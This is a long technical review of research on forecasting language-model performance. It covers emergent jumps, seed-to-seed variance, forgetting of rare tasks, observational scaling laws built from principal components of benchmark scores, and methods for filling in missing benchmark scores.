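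A flat score can also hide two trends that offset each other. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models on six multiple-choice tests on which researchers had reported sudden jumps. They sorted the questions by how well models below the scale of the jump had done on them. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale before it got better. On the easiest, it improved, then worsened, then improved again. The two trends roughly offset each other until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, and at about that point the overall score rose sharply.

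One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from", according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assign a probability of 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't", and only 0.18 to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but ignores the negation does worse than one that guesses.

One of the easy questions is how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models assigned a probability of 0.44 to the first option, 90%, and progressively less to each later option. A bias toward options near the top of the list could produce this pattern without any knowledge of the 1930s. If so, the small models' success on this question would be weak evidence of what larger models know, and a larger model that lost the bias could do worse for a time.

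Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove every jump. When Wu and Lo used a measure that gives partial credit, performance on MMLU and the arithmetic test still rose sharply. Performance improved smoothly on only one of the three tests they examined most closely, a set of questions in Persian.

They also tried to forecast the jumps. Their method fits one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the jump, and averages the two. On MMLU it predicted the rise, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they identified the start of each jump by eye and chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the patterns in the data. Someone forecasting in advance could do neither, so the result is encouraging but not yet a real forecast.

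### How often a task follows the curve

Arithmetic might be an unusual case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common such irregularities are across the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used. A typical scaling law predicts a task score from the model's loss, and in the best case a simple transformation of the loss makes the relationship linear. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) behaved this way. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

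Whether scores followed a clear trend sometimes depended more on the experiment than on the task. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in the results of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in a second project. The two projects used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. The second project found no trend on a reading test because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. When Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets, which one looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or computer code.

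Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute on several popular benchmarks if the amount of training text per parameter is fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly summarizes the field, saying that task scores are noisier than the loss but often follow simple laws in controlled settings. These findings are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues, who doubted that a law found in one setting would hold in another. Their evidence comes from only two projects, and they thought better methods might solve the problem.

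Prediction errors can be small even when the curve is irregular. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts the later accuracy of other models from their earlier results. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. An error of 3.56 points matters little when the score is 70%, but at 3% it could hide the difference between a model that can't add and one that is about to learn how.

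All of these are forecasts of performance on a task from earlier results on the same task, or from the loss. If they fail this often, a forecast of general ability from one task has weak support. The count may slightly overstate how often forecasts based on peaks would fail, because some failures occur when scores stay at the floor for a long stretch and then jump, and a small model with a real peak is already above the floor.

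### Identical recipes, opposite results

Most scaling curves rest on one training run per model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, shows that this can be misleading. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

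At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get something close to the most common result. With some seeds, performance jumped as size increased, while with others it climbed steadily.

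There was one real threshold. No run succeeded with the smallest models, and with width held constant, the first successes appeared suddenly at three layers. This was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so an experiment with only one run per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

The two groups remained when the researchers also scored each answer by the model's highest loss on any token, a measure that changes continuously, so exact scoring did not create the split.

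For a more realistic test, the team used an already trained model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, because training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it again on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, nearly every model scored close to zero. At 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the data, every model scored about 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level when MMLU made up only 10%.

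Models that scored near zero had not learned to reply with one of the listed letters, and learning that format accounted for most of the gap between the groups. Whether a model learned this simple convention depended on chance, and it largely determined the model's score on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. An average across several tests can also depend on chance if they all require the same small skill.

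In a third experiment, the models learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right rule moves "does" to the front, while a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Of 80 six-layer models, most applied the right rule every time and some never did. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. They were too small to learn either rule properly and applied neither consistently, so this score did not reflect partial mastery of the right rule.

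Across 80 seeds, training loss, which measures a model's general ability to predict text, had a smooth distribution with a single mode, while MMLU scores fell into clusters. So two models can be nearly equal overall while only one has the peak ability. Results from a larger model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) are consistent with this. Across only three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, average scores varied by 0.5 points (54.3, 54.0 and 54.5), while scores on a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6.

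Chance can also make larger models look worse. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of model widths and then recovered. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful models kept improving with width. Some of the strange curves that Lourie and colleagues found may have a similar cause.

### Learning a rare task and losing it again

When skills compete for a small model's capacity, rare ones tend to lose out. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard scaling law for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

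L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. Unlimited text removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, which is larger for small models. A small enough model therefore never learns some of what is in the data, however long it trains.

The researchers built a simplified model with room for a fixed number of features, meaning patterns that help with some task. They proved that the model does best by keeping the features with the highest scores, where a feature's score is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature helps. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each has a series of features worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features score 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature scores 0.05. A model with room for four features therefore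 uses all of them for the common task, and a model needs room for at least five to learn anything about the rare one.

Small models also lose what they learn about rare tasks during training. Each batch of examples adjusts the parameters, and a small model uses many of the same parameters for different tasks. When a batch contains a rare task, the model improves at it slightly. The following batches are full of common tasks that the model still hasn't mastered, so they change the parameters a great deal and wipe out the gain before the rare task appears again. A large model masters the common tasks early. After that, they cause only small adjustments, so what the model has learned about the rare task survives until the next example.

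Huang and colleagues tested this by training OLMo models, an open family of language models, at five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed two artificial arithmetic tasks, each using 100 arbitrary tokens, into ordinary text. One task was to compare two items in a hidden order, and the other was to do addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer tasks and could solve examples they had not seen in training. On the addition task, only the larger models learned the general rule, and only when examples were fairly frequent.

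Another experiment separated forgetting from rarity. The models saw the same total number of comparison examples, spread out at one per batch or grouped into clumps of up to 100 every 100 batches. Wider gaps led to worse learning, as expected if the models were forgetting between examples. Ordinary text often randomly pushed the parameters most involved in the task along the direction that mattered for it in the 20-million-parameter model, but had almost no effect in that direction in the 1-billion-parameter model.

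The evidence for forgetting in language models comes from two artificial tasks and models no larger than 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues regard forgetting as one explanation among several, since larger models can also represent more complicated solutions and learn more from each example. But the results do suggest that a small model's peaks will tend to be in tasks that are common in the training data, simple, or both. The researchers point out that adding more examples of a task may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model.

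### Reading a missing peak and a present one

A smaller model's lack of a skill is weak evidence that a larger model will lack it too. GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected its design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. A model may score zero because it is too small, because the scoring hides its progress, because the task is rare in its training data, or because that training run was unlucky.

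Finer measurements can narrow this down. Scoring each digit separately shows whether a model is improving at sums that it still gets wrong, and later work has developed other methods for models whose scores are still at the floor. Signs inside the model can also help. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed five sets of small public models as they learned to continue a repeated sequence, the kind of skill that Baherwani and colleagues also studied. Shortly before the skill appeared, an internal component that attends to the previous token had strengthened to about ten times its starting level. In four of the five sets, this gave an earlier warning than the loss did. However, the warning applied to later training of the same model, not to a larger model. The public models also had only one run per configuration, so they couldn't be used to measure how much the timing varies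 with the random seed.

The presence of a peak is more informative than its absence, at least about the skill itself. If a model trained with a given recipe learns to add long numbers in one run, models of that size can learn the skill from that data, but one failed run doesn't show that they can't. Larger models trained with the same recipe will usually succeed more often, though the counting task was an exception over part of its range.

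Comparing two training recipes takes more than one run of each. Suppose small models learn a skill in 40% of runs with one recipe and 20% with another. With one run of each, the better recipe comes out ahead 32% of the time, the worse one comes out ahead 12% of the time, and they tie 56% of the time. With ten runs of each, the better recipe has more successes 78% of the time and the worse one 11%. Few developers train ten copies of every small model, so many of the peaks they notice will be partly luck.

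None of these experiments tested whether a peak predicts broad capability, and the indirect evidence is unfavourable. When small models differ only in their seed, a peak in one doesn't carry over to a larger model. When they differ in their training data, the peak may show only that one model's data contained more arithmetic. A skill that is rare in the data but that a small model learns in most of its runs would be stronger evidence, because it could mean that the model had learned the common tasks unusually early and had capacity to spare. But such a model should also have a lower loss and a better average score.

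## Forecasting larger models from composite benchmark scores

Smaller models' scores on a single task are often a poor guide to how larger models will do even on that same task, as the arithmetic results show. Combining scores from many tasks may work better. The strongest evidence comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto condensed each model's results on eight benchmarks into three numbers. They used weaker models to learn how those numbers relate to performance on some other task, then predicted how well stronger models would do on it.

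They worked with existing models because a typical family, meaning models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, has only three to five members, too few to fit a reliable curve. There are many models across different families, but one curve based on training compute can't fit them all, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Meta's OPT-66B used more compute than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B but scored 27% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while the smaller model scored 57%.

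### From eight benchmarks to three numbers

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families. A base model has had its initial training on text but has not been tuned to act as an assistant.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that best capture how the models differ. Each model is treated as a point whose eight coordinates are its benchmark scores. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The first component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and the third is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to both. A model's score on a component is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores, and the weights show what the component measures.

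| Benchmark | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
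| XWinograd (pronouns in several languages) | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The first component has only positive weights, so it is a kind of average score. It accounts for nearly 80% of the variation among the models, and all three components together account for about 97%. The other two measure how uneven a model's abilities are. A model scores high on the second if its mathematics and code are strong compared with its common sense. It scores high on the third if its code is strong compared with its mathematics and general knowledge, so the third is close to a direct measure of a coding peak.

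Ruan and colleagues didn't rescale the benchmarks to the same spread, so a test on which the models hardly differ gets little weight. This limits the distortion from tests on which models score near the floor. Each benchmark is informative over only part of the range of ability. Weak models score near the floor on MMLU and GSM8K, and strong ones score near the ceiling on HellaSwag and Winogrande. The first principal component, which combines the benchmarks, tracks progress over about five orders of magnitude of compute.

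The method rests on three equations. In the first, each benchmark score B is roughly a weighted sum of the three components:

B ≈ γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + γ₃S₃

Within a family, each component S changes in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S ≈ θ·log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. For the first component, a straight line accounts for more than 90% of the variation within each family that the researchers plotted. A tenfold increase in compute raises this component by 0.52 in Llama-2 and by 0.13 in OPT, although the Llama-2 line is fitted to only three models. The other two components follow compute less closely. In Qwen1.5 they barely change with compute. In StarCoder, a family trained on code, the third component rises steadily, so the larger models are stronger at coding relative to their other abilities.

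Finally, the score Y on the target task follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

Y ≈ 1/(1 + e^−P), where P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

An extra constant lets the curve start above zero where needed. The method's strongest assumption is that the weights β and α are the same for every family. If this holds, families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the three components, and a model from any family can help fit the curve.

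### Predicting the stronger models

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, and predicted the other 30 models' scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Many of the weaker models could already do the two arithmetic tasks, so for those tasks the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter and dropped GSM8K from the predictors.

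The table gives typical errors on the stronger models in percentage points, calculated as the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors.

| Target task | Training compute | One component | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 60 | 13 | 22 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 23 | 11 | 18 |

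Forecasts using three components were the most accurate on every task, though by very little on the Persian questions. Forecasts from parameter count alone were much worse, with errors of 16 to 72 points. In several cases the weaker models had scored only slightly above chance, but the curve still showed roughly where performance would start to rise sharply.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. By September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In the updated results, the three-component forecasts had typical errors of 6 to 11 points on the four tasks, compared with 11 to 35 points for forecasts based on compute. The researchers said the formula for mathematics word problems answered without written-out reasoning was somewhat inaccurate, but it still predicted scores better than compute did. Since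 they could not adjust the formulas after seeing the new scores, these results are better evidence than those from the original split.

The forecasts for agents attracted the most attention. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, for example by issuing commands and reading the results. On two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, the researchers hid the top tenth of models and predicted their scores from the rest. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard, even though the hidden models were more than 10 points ahead of the others. But the only hidden models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When the researchers hid the top fifth on AgentBench, the error rose to nearly 8 points and the forecasts were too low.

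None of these tests predicts a large model's performance from a small model's results alone. To forecast GPT-4's agent score, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's own results on MMLU, HumanEval and the other benchmarks, and used the weaker models only to set the weights on those results. A developer who wants a forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet must first estimate its components by extending the trend from smaller models in its family, and any error in that estimate affects the final prediction. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly apply to decisions about initial training.

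### One component or several

Information about the shape of a model's profile, beyond its average score, clearly improved the forecasts. The first component alone, which reflects the average, predicted scores on the Persian questions and on multiplication better than compute did. It did worse than compute on unscrambling words and on subtraction, where it was off by 60 points. On the agent tasks, its typical errors were about 8 and 14 points, well above those of the three-component forecasts.

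The choice of three components is less secure than the table suggests. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because that number did best in most of their experiments, so the test results influenced the method. On AgentBoard, two components did better, with an error of 3.6 points. Extra components also make the curve more likely to fit noise. Summed across the compute limits the researchers tried, the error on the Persian questions was more than six times as large with three components as with one.

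The composite also failed to forecast performance on some tasks. Its typical error was 31 points for writing words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, slightly larger than the error when forecasting from model size. Ruan and colleagues suspected that none of the eight benchmarks measures the skill this task requires.

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks with a single combined score, comes closer to measuring broad capability than any of these targets. When the models wrote out their reasoning, compute predicted the combined score with an error of about 6 points, compared with 10 for the three components. Without written-out reasoning, the components did better, with an error of 5 points compared with 8 for compute. Ruan and colleagues suggest that combining many tasks removes noise, which would make a crude predictor good enough. If so, knowing a model's peak abilities would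 improve forecasts least when the outcome is broad capability, the subject of this report.

### What the coding test added

Because each component is a weighted sum of benchmarks, the fitted curve can be rewritten with one weight per benchmark. For AgentBench, HumanEval has the largest weight (2.63), followed by MMLU (2.34), and no other weight exceeds 0.82. For AgentBoard, HumanEval has a weight of 3.36 and GSM8K has 2.28, while MMLU's weight is close to zero.

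Suppose a model scores 10% on AgentBench and then gains 20 points on HumanEval alone. The formula predicts that its AgentBench score will rise to about 15%. If the 20 points were instead spread evenly over the seven benchmarks in the formula, the model's mean would rise by the same amount, but the predicted AgentBench score would be about 12%.

The largest StarCoder model and OPT-6.7B, which was trained on general text, have almost the same mean score (43% and 42%) over the seven benchmarks that the published formula for two-digit multiplication uses. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, StarCoder scores 34% and OPT less than 1%. The formula predicts 34% on two-digit multiplication for StarCoder and 6% for OPT, and the coding scores account for essentially all of the difference.

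A narrow skill, coding, therefore improved the forecast only because the fitting procedure had identified it from other models' results on the target task. Taking each model's highest score would have missed it, because every model in the published table scores highest on HellaSwag, Winogrande or XWinograd. The last two are easy to score well on because each question has two options, so guessing earns 50%. Coding was one of the lowest scores for most of the base models, and it was informative only when compared with other models' coding scores.

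The weights are also an unreliable guide to which skills matter. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight (34.27) belongs to XWinograd, which tests pronoun understanding in several languages, followed by HumanEval (20.39). Understanding pronouns seems unlikely to help a model subtract. Benchmark scores rise and fall together, so very different sets of weights can fit the same data about equally well. For word problems with written-out reasoning, one of the paper's fits gives HumanEval more weight than MMLU (3.68 and 2.90), and another gives MMLU about twice as much as HumanEval (5.03 and 2.58). The agent formulas may be just as unstable, because few models had scores on those tests. HumanEval's high weight on both collections is somewhat reassuring and makes sense, since models often act by writing commands in these tasks.

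### Small models and their larger siblings

The published scores also allow a rough test of whether a peak score or an average better predicts a larger model's performance. Nine families have complete scores in the table for both a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters and one with 6 to 8 billion. The outcome to predict is the larger model's mean on the six listed benchmarks other than HumanEval. Ranking the families by the smaller models' mean on the same six benchmarks puts 31 of the 36 pairs of families in the right order, or 86%. Ranking them by the smaller models' HumanEval scores gets 21 pairs right and 12 wrong, with three ties between models that scored zero. Counting each tie as half right gives about 62%.

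Most of the mistakes involve StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, two families trained for programming. The small DeepSeek-Coder model was the best of the nine at coding, but the larger one came sixth on the other benchmarks. The small StarCoder model was fourth at coding, and the larger one came last on the other benchmarks. Without these two families, HumanEval orders about 83% of pairs correctly, nearly as many as the mean, which stays at 86%. So a high coding score was a good sign except in models specialised in code, where it was misleading.

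Nine families are too few for a firm conclusion. The average also has an advantage because the predictor and the outcome use the same six benchmarks. Among the general-purpose families, Gemma and Qwen1.5 were trained on several times as much text as the rest and came first and second on almost every measure, so nearly any test would have put them at the top. But this comparison is closer to the original question than the forecasts for GPT-4, because it uses only the small models' scores to predict how the larger models in the same families will rank.

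### Does the composite only measure size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, makes two objections to this approach. The first principal component may be little more than a stand-in for model size, and principal component analysis does not account for measurement error. If a model loses points because a benchmark has confusing instructions, the method treats the loss as a lack of ability.

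The thesis proposes a statistical model with five underlying abilities that depend partly on the number of parameters, plus a separate error term for each test. It compares this with the approach of Ruan and colleagues, using 4,395 AI models and 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Each subtask in turn served as the target. Both methods estimated abilities from the other 18 subtasks, fitted the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the target, and predicted the highest 20%.

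The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The new model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap in the averages came from one subtask.

These results count against the strong form of the first objection, that the first component is only a stand-in for size. If it were, the composite should forecast about as well as size does, but its error was less than half as large. Size also explains only part of the correlation between subtasks, which averages 0.64 and falls to 0.48 after adjusting for size. In the thesis, a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation is replaced in the new model by two factors with 41% and 36%. But another version, which transformed the scores in the same way and left size out, produced nearly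 the same split, so the transformation seems to have caused the change, with little contribution from size.

A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the 77 models in Ruan and colleagues' study ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and almost any sensible average can separate models that far apart. Success across that range is weak evidence that a score can help a developer choose between two small models of the same size, which is harder. The comparison of nine families holds size roughly constant, but the models still differ greatly in how much text they were trained on.

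### The best scores at each level of compute

A forecaster can also use training compute instead of small models' scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses only the compute from a model's initial training to predict how well the best models will do after post-training, the further training that prepares a model for use. The data cover about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 newly tested ones on six benchmarks.

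For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a curve that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should fall on or below. They call it a capability boundary:

q = y₀ + L/(1 + e^−(a + b·log C))

Here y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and b determine where the rise occurs and how steep it is. A few outliers could have distorted a curve through the very highest scores. At 10^24 operations, the boundary is at 83% for following instructions, 70% for BIG-Bench Hard, 54% for the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 42% for GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions.

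To test whether the boundaries hold over time, the researchers divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curves to one period and checked them on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. More new models than expected beat the boundary in mathematics, especially in the earliest comparison, and to a lesser extent in instruction following. The best mathematics scores at a given level of compute were therefore still rising as training methods improved. Accounting for compute modestly improved the forecasts, reducing the average error in the intended share across all six benchmarks from 3.6 points with a flat line to 2.2 with the curves.

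Base models trained with more compute often scored below those trained with less, while the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently. Base models were already close to that boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A small base model's poor mathematics score may therefore reflect a lack of post-training as much as a lack of ability.

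The same drift could affect forecasts from composite scores. The weights in a composite reflect how benchmarks and target tasks were related in the weaker models, under the training methods used for those models. If developers find a way to make models better at mathematics without much change in other abilities, a composite that leaves mathematics out will predict mathematics scores that are too low, even if it worked well on the previous generation.

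## Recovering a model's scorecard from five benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues used a fixed set of benchmarks to predict a model's score on one other task at a time. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) took whatever scores a model already had and predicted all the others. Five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to recover the rest of a model's public scores with a typical error of about 4 percentage points.

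### A mostly empty table

Microsoft researchers Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which range from coding and mathematics to long documents and images. Public sources supplied 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores, or 23.3%. The table was even sparser at first, so they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. They also kept only one version of each benchmark and one setting of each model, because near-duplicates would have made prediction too easy.

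About four in five scores came from AI developers' own publications, and testing conditions varied. Changing the testing software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points, so no method could predict these scores perfectly.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that two factors largely determine a model's scores. These factors resemble the components of Ruan and colleagues. Each model has a value for each factor, and each benchmark has a value for how much each factor affects its scores. When they hid some known scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest error.

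They also examined parts of the table with no gaps. For 42 models and four benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation and two explained 98%. For six models and 13 benchmarks, the figures were 90% and 96%. The six-model result is weaker evidence, because six models can differ from one another in at most five independent ways, and two factors would explain much of that variation even in random data.

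The first factor is close to an average score. Every benchmark contributes to it in the same direction and by a similar amount, and it ranks models in nearly the same order as their mean standardized score (a correlation of 0.89). The second factor separates coding and long documents from web search and contest mathematics. It doesn't order models by strength, partly because the method makes the two factors uncorrelated.

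### Filling in a missing score

The prediction method, called BenchPress, first converts each percentage score s to

log(s/(100 − s))

This spreads out scores near 0 and 100, so that going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. The method then expresses each converted score as a number of standard deviations above or below the benchmark's mean. Its prediction for a model on a benchmark is

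x = a + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

This version describes each model with three numbers, its average over its known scores (a) and two leanings (the u's). The two v's describe the benchmark. The published formula has two more terms, but the standardizing step makes both zero. To find the u's and v's, the method holds one set fixed while it fits the other to the known scores, then swaps them and repeats.

Suppose a benchmark's mean corresponds to 50% and its standard deviation is 1.5 on the converted scale. A model that is one standard deviation above average elsewhere would have a predicted score of 82%. If its leanings lower x by 0.3, the prediction falls to 74%.

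To test the method, the researchers hid half of each model's scores. Guessing the benchmark's mean gave a median error of about 10 points, and a crude adjustment for the model's overall strength cut this to about 8. BenchPress reduced it to 4.6, so a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses helps to predict its individual scores. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, the completed table had them in the right order 92% of the time.

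### Which five benchmarks

The researchers then looked for a small set of benchmarks, called probes, that every model could take. They added one probe at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the error most.

| Choice of probes | The five benchmarks | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Any benchmark | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many subjects), Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 3.93 points |
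| Cheap benchmarks only | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (editing code), MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 4.55 points |

Trying all 53,130 possible sets of five from the 25 cheap benchmarks reduced the error only to 4.47 points.

These errors look smaller than they would be in practice. The researchers chose the probes with the same table they used to measure the errors, and they counted the probe scores as predictions with zero error. Probes could account for as much as 16% of the scores counted, so the median error on the scores BenchPress had to predict must be higher.

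A test on 27 newly released models avoids the first problem. For each one, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier, then received a few randomly chosen scores for the new model. The median error for a typical model was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Known scores again counted as zero error, which lowers the median error most for models with few scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21, so once ten are known, its reported median error of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of its 11 real errors. The median is less distorted for the three models with the most scores. With five scores known, it was 4.7 points for GPT-5, 5.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is still accurate enough to be useful, given that nobody had chosen the five tests to predict the others.

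### Which scores were hard to predict

Median errors hide the large misses. A range that contained the true score 90% of the time had to be about 27 points wide.

Benchmarks were harder to predict when scores varied widely between models, when few models had taken them, or when no other benchmark correlated strongly with them. A collection of safety tests had the weakest correlation with its closest benchmark, at 0.62, followed by a test of finding information in long conversations, at 0.68. For ComplexFuncBench, which tests the use of software tools, predictions from the closest benchmark had a median error of 11 points.

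For most benchmarks, the closest match looked far better, with a median correlation of 0.97. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and the researchers picked the best match from many candidates. If a benchmark had 100 unrelated candidates and shared five models with each, the best correlation would exceed 0.97 by chance nearly half the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly warn about a 0.99 correlation between a test of office work and a test of web search.

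Hiding all benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference to BenchPress's accuracy. It could apparently predict a mathematics score about as well without other mathematics scores. A strong general factor would produce this result.

Models were harder to predict when they had few known scores or no close counterpart in the table. Predictions for new models were also worse when BenchPress had learned only from the oldest models. Low-scoring models were harder to predict than high-scoring ones, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to start from a small model.

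### Probes are not peaks

Five narrow benchmarks can stand in for a broad average because they are a well-chosen sample and scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. The researchers fixed the five in advance, and a model's low scores on them count as much as its high ones, so the result doesn't support using peaks as predictors.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not test a method that uses each model's highest score. A highest score often reflects an easy test. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 100% on AIME 2025, which doesn't distinguish it from other models with full marks. A peak relative to a model's peers is more informative, but in BenchPress it mainly affects the u's, which raise predictions on some benchmarks and lower them on others.

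BenchPress predicts a model's scores from that model's other scores. It does not predict the scores of a larger successor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that Ruan and colleagues' approach is better suited to predicting a stronger model's performance when only weaker models are available to learn from.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) shows that such predictions can fail badly in a related problem, estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from a tenth of its questions. The researchers fitted several methods to weaker models and applied them to the strongest 30%. All but one did worse than averaging the model's scores on a random sample of questions, because the patterns in the weaker models' answers no longer held.

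### How many factors?

Earlier studies also found that scores move together, but they disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation, and interpreted them as comprehension, predicting text and reasoning. The factors were only moderately correlated (0.22 to 0.51). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so a single average would hide this trade-off. With only 29 models, though, the three-factor description fitted the data poorly.

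*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed 591 models' scores on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite the figure as 85%, but the published paper gives 66%.) A weaker second factor covered knowledge and reading.

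The tests were much alike, since nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow choice of tests may have inflated the general factor, and they leave open whether that factor reflects intelligence or learned expertise.

Greg Burnham's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI used newer and harder benchmarks. The first component was again a kind of average and explained about half of the variation. The second, which contrasts skill at multi-step work with tools with skill at vision and mathematics, was barely larger than expected from random data. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

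The shares of variation in these studies are not directly comparable, because the studies use different tests, models and ways of handling missing scores. Burnham's second component suggests that some peaks occur because a developer has worked harder on some skills than on others. If so, a small model's peak may recur in its successor because the developer's priorities stay the same, whether or not the successor is broadly capable.

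### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this shared variation into a single number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D))

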